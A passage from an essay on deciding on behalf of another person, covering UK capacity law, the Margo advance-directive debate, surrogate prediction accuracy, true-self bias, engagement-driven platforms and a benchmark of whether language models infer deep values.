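Neither standard settles the parent's case. Suppose the parent is unconscious after an accident, and the chooser can somehow tell what the parent would have said at any moment of the past few weeks. If the parent would have accepted the evening at 45 moments and refused it at 55, the chooser still has to decide which answer to reconstruct.

### The law in England and Wales

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. An unwise decision alone does not show a lack of capacity. An angry parent who turns down the evening can normally do all four things, so nobody may use the Act to overrule them.

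When someone does lack capacity, the chooser must act in their best interests. Section 4(6) lists what the chooser has to consider, as far as they can reasonably find it out:

- the person's "past and present wishes and feelings", and in particular anything relevant they wrote down while they had capacity
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision if they had capacity
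- the other factors they would be likely to consider.

The chooser must also consult carers and anyone the person has named, where practicable and appropriate. The list puts past wishes beside present ones and feelings beside values, without weights, and leaves the chooser to balance them. According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the Act does not define best interests because it covers such a wide range of decisions. Birchley and Finnerty (2026) explain in *Freedom isn't free* that the Law Commission considered both standards in the 1990s and recommended a compromise, a best interests test with a strong element of substituted judgement.

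Other parts of section 4 are more useful for someone whose preferences waver. The chooser must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, and must help them take part in the decision as fully as possible. If a man is confused by a fever on Monday and will probably be lucid by Wednesday, a decision that can wait until Wednesday should usually wait.

The 2015 court case *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* shows how a judge can weigh the items on the list. A hospital wanted to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man, who would probably die without the operation. He had a long-standing mental illness, heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and lacked capacity to decide. The judge visited him in hospital, found him firmly against the operation, and refused to authorise it. The judge treated the man's religious beliefs as part of who he was, even though they were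 closely connected to his illness.

Finding out what someone wants doesn't help them if nobody can provide it. Birchley and Finnerty analysed what 65 patients, relatives, health professionals and lawyers told them between 2021 and 2023. One lawyer described people who had spent decades in hospital because no community care provider was able and willing to take them, or because there was no money. Courts deal firmly with a chooser who skips proper steps, such as consulting the person, but they can do much less when the chooser follows every step and has only one poor option to offer.

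### "Will and preferences"

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities instead requires measures concerning a person's legal capacity to respect that person's "rights, will and preferences". The committee that monitors the Convention holds that best interests decisions are incompatible with this, and that choosers should look for the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. *Held but not healed* (2026) makes a similar criticism of coercion in mental health care, arguing that when clinicians or courts define someone's best interests, they displace the person's own understanding of safety and recovery. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, wants the law to give more weight to will and preferences but denies that it can or should abolish every decision made on someone's behalf.

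The Convention defines neither "will" nor "preferences". In 2019, the psychiatrist George Szmukler proposed that a person's will consists of their deeply held and reasonably stable beliefs, values and commitments. A preference, in his narrower use of the word, is an inclination the person has now, however forcefully they express it. The two usually agree. When they seriously conflict and much is at stake, he would follow the will, and he counts the conflict as a sign that the person's capacity to decide is impaired.

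Szmukler's clearest example is a person who has had several psychotic episodes and writes, while well, that doctors should treat the next one even if the person objects. When the episode comes, the person objects. He would have the doctors treat them as a last resort, because obeying the objection would go against what the person stands for. *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* reduces a similar approach to two questions for a decision with serious consequences: what are the person's will and preferences, and is the decision consistent with them?

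Szmukler's proposal gives only limited help to the person choosing for the parent. The wish for the Thursday evening wavers, so it would count as a mere preference. The commitment to the children is stable, but it doesn't settle whether the parent should have one more evening with them.

The distinction is hardest to apply when an illness has lasted for years. Someone with severe anorexia may have organised her life around eating as little as possible, more consistently than most people pursue anything. This looks like her will if we judge by stability and coherence. A doctor who says that she really wants to live must rely on other evidence, such as how she was before the illness or how other patients felt after they recovered. Both are reasonable evidence, but the second is about other people.

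A chooser's interpretation of a person can also change that person. Skowron (2019) argues in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'* that the best interpretation therefore can't simply be the most accurate one. If a friend keeps telling the parent "You're a family person at heart", the parent may become one, or may stop mentioning how tired they are. Such influence can be supportive or abusive, and a chooser who thinks only about accuracy will overlook it.

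### The case of Margo

Philosophers have discussed the conflict between past and present wishes mostly through one patient. In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described his visits to Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book seemed to change at random from day to day, and she painted much the same picture again and again. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

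In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. In his example, she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure. Dworkin concluded that her doctors should respect the document, though he found this conclusion hard to accept.

Dworkin's argument depends on a distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. They end when the person changes, so a grown woman gains nothing from being given the doll she longed for at six. Critical interests concern whether the things one cares about actually happen, even if one never experiences them. A sailor may want his wooden boat to survive him, and his friends can look after it for his sake once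 he is dead. Margo's wish not to end her life in dementia was a critical interest. On his view, it is still hers, although she no longer understands it.

Dworkin also needs to explain why the earlier Margo has authority over the later one. He holds that only the earlier Margo was autonomous, meaning able to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self". In his view, the interests people define for themselves while they have this ability remain their most important ones after they lose it.

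Rebecca Dresser objected that a doctor has to decide for the patient as they are now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her 1986 argument, a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so it is too late to serve interests the patient no longer has. She also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed so drastically is still the same person, since one person's advance directive has no authority over another's treatment. Replying to Dworkin in 1995, she added that many people take life as it comes and do not try to give it an overall shape. Also, people who sign an advance directive have never lived with dementia and may expect it to be worse than it is.

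Dworkin can answer part of this with the example of the sailor's boat, which shows that we sometimes serve a past interest in the present. But nobody suffers when the friends varnish the boat, whereas Margo would lose a life she enjoys. Dresser's point about ignorance is harder to answer, because if the document rested on a false picture of dementia, it is weak evidence even of what the earlier Margo cared about.

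Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in 1999. She accepts that a person can lose so much capacity that their earlier interests should govern, but she thinks the loss must be greater than Dworkin does. His idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having values and acting on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often damages the second ability first. A woman who used to prize her independence may now be too confused to plan a day, yet still care about her family and think it good to help others. Jaworska holds that this woman's present values should guide her treatment, and that the person choosing for her should do the planning she no longer can.

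On this view, the doctors need to know whether Margo still has values, as well as whether she is happy. If she only enjoys painting, as one enjoys warm weather, her earlier wishes may still prevail. If she would be ashamed of a careless picture, or feel she had let someone down by not finishing a picture, she still has values, and the doctors should give her the antibiotics. Relatives may find the difference hard to judge in someone who speaks little.

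Seana Shiffrin would set the threshold even lower, because she thinks exercising one's own will deserves protection even if the choices express no values. In later, unpublished work, Jaworska argues that strength should matter even below her threshold. If the earlier person had only a weak preference for dying and the present patient has a substantial interest in living, the present interest should take priority. Jennifer Hawkins's *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* separates the question of what is best for a patient from the question of what her doctors owe her, which these debates tend to conflate. It may be best for a patient to live, and her doctors may still owe it to her to respect her refusal.

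People also differ on how strictly others should follow their earlier wishes. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and how much freedom doctors and relatives should have to override their answer. About 39 per cent would allow none, 31 per cent would allow complete freedom, and the rest fell in between. Dworkin's answer suits some of these patients and Dresser's suits others. A chooser should also ask the person how much freedom they would allow, if the person can still be asked.

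The parent's calm and angry moments differ from Margo's earlier and later lives because the parent can value things in both moods. Neither mood therefore has the authority that Dworkin gives the earlier Margo. The moods also alternate, so the parent can look back on each while in the other.

### What people say when calm

Psychiatric advance directives make use of such alternation by letting people who have been through mental health crises state how they want doctors to treat them in the next one. Some include a "Ulysses clause", named after the sailor who had himself tied to the mast, in which the person tells doctors to ignore any objections they make during the crisis. Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, argue that directives should be able to override what people say in a crisis if support hasn't restored their competence to decide.

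Many patients want to use directives. In a survey of 1,011 people using mental health services in five American cities, between 66 and 77 per cent said they would complete one if they had help, though only 4 to 13 per cent had done so. In a trial with 469 people, 61 per cent of those offered help completed a directive, against 3 per cent of the others. Even among 67 Irish patients whom doctors had committed against their will, 84 per cent said a year after leaving hospital that they were interested in writing one.

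Scholten and colleagues report that patients did not refuse all treatment in any of 402 advance directives from the United States, Britain and India, although psychiatrists have worried that they would. Patients mostly chose between treatments. In one set of 106 directives, 81 per cent named drugs the patient would accept and 64 per cent named drugs the patient refused.

These calm statements are better evidence than Margo's document, because people who have been through a crisis know what they are writing about. They can also revise the directive after another crisis. In a British trial of a similar kind of plan, 90 per cent of the people interviewed soon after making a plan said they would recommend it to others, and 82 per cent still said so 15 months later. The share who felt more in control of their condition fell further, from 71 to 56 per cent. Scholten and colleagues suggest that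 staff often had not followed the plans.

What a parent says when calm can still mislead, because calm parents tend to forget the bad hours. The chooser should ask soon after a bad evening, when the parent is no longer angry but still remembers the evening, and ask again a few weeks later.

### Regret and sacrifice

Since behaviour alone fits many accounts of what someone wants, a chooser has to add assumptions about which signs to trust. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong discusses one of the most natural assumptions, which is that people who say "I shouldn't have done that" wanted something other than what they did. He distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting the decision itself. Someone who carried an umbrella all day under a clear sky may wish they had left it at home and still not think they chose badly. A parent who says "I knew it was wrong when I said it" is reporting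 a lapse, which is much better evidence that the remark didn't express what they wanted.

Regret misleads when people feel it only because others expect it. A mother who takes a weekend away may say she regrets it because her own mother disapproves, then book another the following month. Regret also depends on the situation people are in when they look back, as it did for Joe and his cake. The chooser can check whether the regret changes what the person does, since a parent who arranges next week differently probably meant it.

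A parent who turned down a promotion to be home by six has given stronger evidence of putting the children first than one who just says so, because past sacrifices are harder to fake. But a sacrifice shows what the parent wanted when they made it, and people may keep defending a decision because of what they gave up for it. Some sacrifices also weren't really optional, as when a father left a job because no nursery would take his son. He gave up a great deal without choosing between the two. The most telling sacrifices are ones the parent keeps making in different moods, when they could stop without anyone noticing.

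### Brief hypothetical questions

Armstrong's brief questions are meant to bring out standing preferences that a person isn't thinking about at the time. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he says the prompt could be a friend's question or a television news item. It should be the first of its kind in a short period, such as a week, so that the answer reflects the person and not a series of earlier prompts. He calls such questions one-step hypotheticals when they raise something the person hasn't considered before. A chooser might ask the parent, "If the children spent the summer with their grandparents, what would you miss?"

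Armstrong expects the answers to contradict each other, depending on how and when someone asks. He still thinks they are very informative, and that the pattern of contradictions is informative too. Suppose the chooser asks about the weekly evening in two ways and in both moods, and gets the following invented results.

| Share of answers favouring the evening | Good mood | Bad mood |
|---|---|---|
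| "Would you like Thursdays with the children?" | 90% | 40% |
| "Would you give up your free Thursdays?" | 70% | 20% |

The wording shifts the answers by 20 points and the mood shifts them by 50. The chooser can treat the effect of the wording as noise and average it out, but shouldn't assume that the effect of the mood is noise too.

*Normative assumptions* explains why we make this kind of distinction. Armstrong points out that much of what we call rationality is a view about what shouldn't matter to a choice. Hearing a high random number makes people offer more for a product, and nearly everyone calls this a bias. He then imagines the seller insulting or complimenting the buyers, or the exchange being broadcast to the world. The buyers' offers might shift just as much, but we would be less inclined to call the shift a bias, because we think insults and public reputation matter to people.

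Armstrong adds that people tell stories about themselves that center on a few complex feelings and treat small isolated tastes as quirks. Most observers would therefore include love for one's children in the story and leave out a taste for chocolate. He concedes that different people and cultures would tell the story differently. The stories are useful evidence of what people consider important, but a chooser who relies on the usual story may choose wrongly for someone who doesn't fit it.

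A question can also create the preference it was meant to find. One reader asked Armstrong whether people might answer at random and then stick to the answer to seem consistent. His method partly avoids this because an AI system would estimate people's answers to most of the questions without asking them. A friend or relative has to ask, so they should keep the questions few and avoid telling the person what the answers suggest overall.

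### How accurately relatives predict

Relatives of incapacitated patients usually have all these kinds of evidence, often collected over decades. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, assessed how well they use it by combining 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and relatives or other surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across more than 19,000 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

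Since tossing a coin would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, 68 per cent is a modest success. Consulting two relatives would help if their mistakes were independent. If yes and no were equally likely, and each relative were right 68 per cent of the time, they would be right about 82 per cent of the time when they agreed:

0.68² / (0.68² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.82.

But relatives tend to make the same mistakes, because they have heard the same family stories and share many of the same values.

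Surrogates also project their own wishes onto the person they are deciding for. Angela Fagerlin, Peter Ditto and colleagues (2001) asked surrogates what they would want for themselves and what the other person would want. One of their two studies involved 361 older outpatients and the people those patients had chosen to decide for them. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patients'. Projection can give the right answer, because people often want what their relatives want, but it fails when their wishes differ.

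Ditto and colleagues (2001) tested whether talking things over helps surrogates predict what a patient wants. In their trial of 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and their surrogates, some surrogates saw the patient's written directive before making their predictions, and some also discussed it with the patient. Neither approach made the predictions significantly more accurate, although discussion made some pairs feel that they understood each other better. A chooser's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how well they know the person.

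Part of the difficulty is that patients change their minds. Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that asked patients the same questions more than once, and found that more than 70 per cent of preferences about care at the end of life stayed the same. Preferences were steadier among seriously ill patients than among older people in reasonable health. If a quarter of the answers change, a relative who remembered every earlier answer would be right about only three quarters of the present ones. Some of the error that researchers attribute to relatives may therefore come from patients changing their minds.

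Wendler and Annette Rid (2011) reviewed 40 studies and found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from their decisions, often for months and sometimes for years. Knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted frequently made this easier to bear. This is a good reason to leave instructions, even if they don't make relatives' predictions much more accurate.

### Seeing one's own values in other people

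Choosers who look for someone's deeper preference are likely to settle on the one they approve of. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people whose behaviour had changed and asked participants how far the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Participants saw more of the true self in changes they thought morally good than in changes they thought bad.

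Their second study used changes on which liberals and conservatives disagree, and each group tended to find the true self in the behaviour that fitted its own values. In the third study, the pattern held whether the behaviour came from the person's feelings or from their considered beliefs. This suggests that observers don't consistently follow any of the theories of depth that philosophers defend. They may instead find the true self in either the person's feelings or the person's principles, depending on which they prefer.

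Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2018) later found a similar belief in a good true self among people in Colombia, Singapore and Russia, and even among people with a low opinion of human nature. In the experiments, observers judged strangers from short descriptions. A daughter who has known her father for fifty years has much more evidence, but the studies of projection suggest that knowing someone well doesn't remove the problem.

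This bias is especially likely in the parent's case, because people admire love for one's children far more than a taste for chocolate. A chooser can test for it by imagining the reverse case, a chocolate maker who has spent thirty years perfecting her recipes, lies awake over a spoiled batch, and sees her nephews with mild pleasure on most Sundays. Everything the chooser counted as evidence of depth in the parent now favours the chocolate. If they still feel sure that her deeper preference must be for the nephews, they are judging by what they admire.

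### Platforms that serve impulses

Social media companies choose for people each time their systems decide which post or video comes next. These systems learn mostly from what users click on and how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, examines what goes wrong when they do. In its model, a user has an impulsive side, which responds to whatever is in front of it, and a considered side, which weighs time on the app against other things the user could do. The considered side decides whether to open the app, but the impulsive side can keep the user there afterwards.

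A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the first video is worth 3 to the user by their own considered standards and each later one is worth −1, so they would like to stop after the first. After each video, their impulsive side still leads them to watch another with probability *p*, so they watch *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted videos on average.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
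| Videos watched | 2 | 10 |
| Value to the user | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 9 = −6 |

A platform that measures success by videos watched will choose the content in the right-hand column, and collecting more data of the same kind would only confirm that choice. A better sign is whether users come back over months or delete the app, since the considered side has more influence over that decision. But people may also come back out of habit or because their friends are there.

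Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Twitter by comparing the posts its algorithm selected for users with the most recent posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers instead ranked posts by what users said they wanted, there was less anger. Asking people what they want is therefore an improvement on counting clicks, though it may also show them more of what they already agree with.

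### Predicting one patient's wishes

Because relatives predict so poorly, Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that hospitals might use a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that draws on the wishes of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. There was some reason to expect this to work, because Renate Houts and colleagues had found in 2002 that assuming a patient wanted what most patients want was about as accurate as asking the surrogate. But such a rule is wrong about everyone with unusual wishes, and it ignores a patient's own reasons.

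Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a personalised version. They would train a language model on material by or about the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, and then use it to predict what the patient would choose. Relatives and doctors would still make the decision, with the prediction to help them.

Much of the evidence that this might work comes from questions outside medicine. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model to predict each person's answers to a standard social survey. The model matched about 69 per cent of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own answers, so Park and colleagues describe the model as 85 per cent as accurate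 as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. This is a fair way to score a predictor, because nobody can reliably predict answers that change within two weeks. But survey opinions are easier to check than wishes about dying, and the participants had given long interviews designed to draw them out.

A model trained on everyday messages would learn from worse evidence. People write to complain, arrange and entertain, and they write differently to a sister than to an employer. The parent's messages might contain hundreds of complaints about bedtime. A careful reader would notice that the parent constantly writes about the children and never mentions chocolate. A model that learned only the tone of the messages might predict that the parent would welcome a rest from the children. The prediction would be written in the parent's own style, which could make it more convincing than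 the evidence justified.

### Deep values and surface patterns

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether language models infer people's values or only the surface features of what they choose. It defines deep values as things people want to want, as in Frankfurt's account, such as justice or loyalty, and shallow preferences as tastes, such as liking formal language.

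The test starts with choices that either preference would explain, then offers a choice that distinguishes them. Suppose a parent repeatedly chooses an evening at home with the children over an evening out alone. An assistant could infer that the parent wants to be with the children or wants to stay at home. The parent can then either go out with the children or stay at home alone. The assistant's prediction of that choice shows which preference it inferred.

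The researchers built 400 such patterns, set in areas such as health care, law and shopping. A model saw 5, 20 or 40 of a user's choices and then predicted a new one in which the value and the surface feature favoured different options. Across nine models and about 105,000 predictions, the models followed the deep value only 30 per cent of the time, and every model scored below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Seeing more examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same families.

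Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to only 33 per cent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, apparently because they focused on the surface features. The rate also varied by value, with the models following tradition 51 per cent of the time and universalism, which includes concern for all people, 42 per cent.

Some of the predictions that lower a model's score may be reasonable, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and don't show that the user cared about the value more than the style. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They didn't measure how often people would infer the value from the same examples. In one of their checks, people predicted the choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The nine models,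 which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also no longer the most capable, so the scores may not hold for current systems.

The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options reflected, so they seem to have trouble working out the value from a series of choices. An assistant that had watched the parent stay home with the children for forty evenings should ask why before booking anything.
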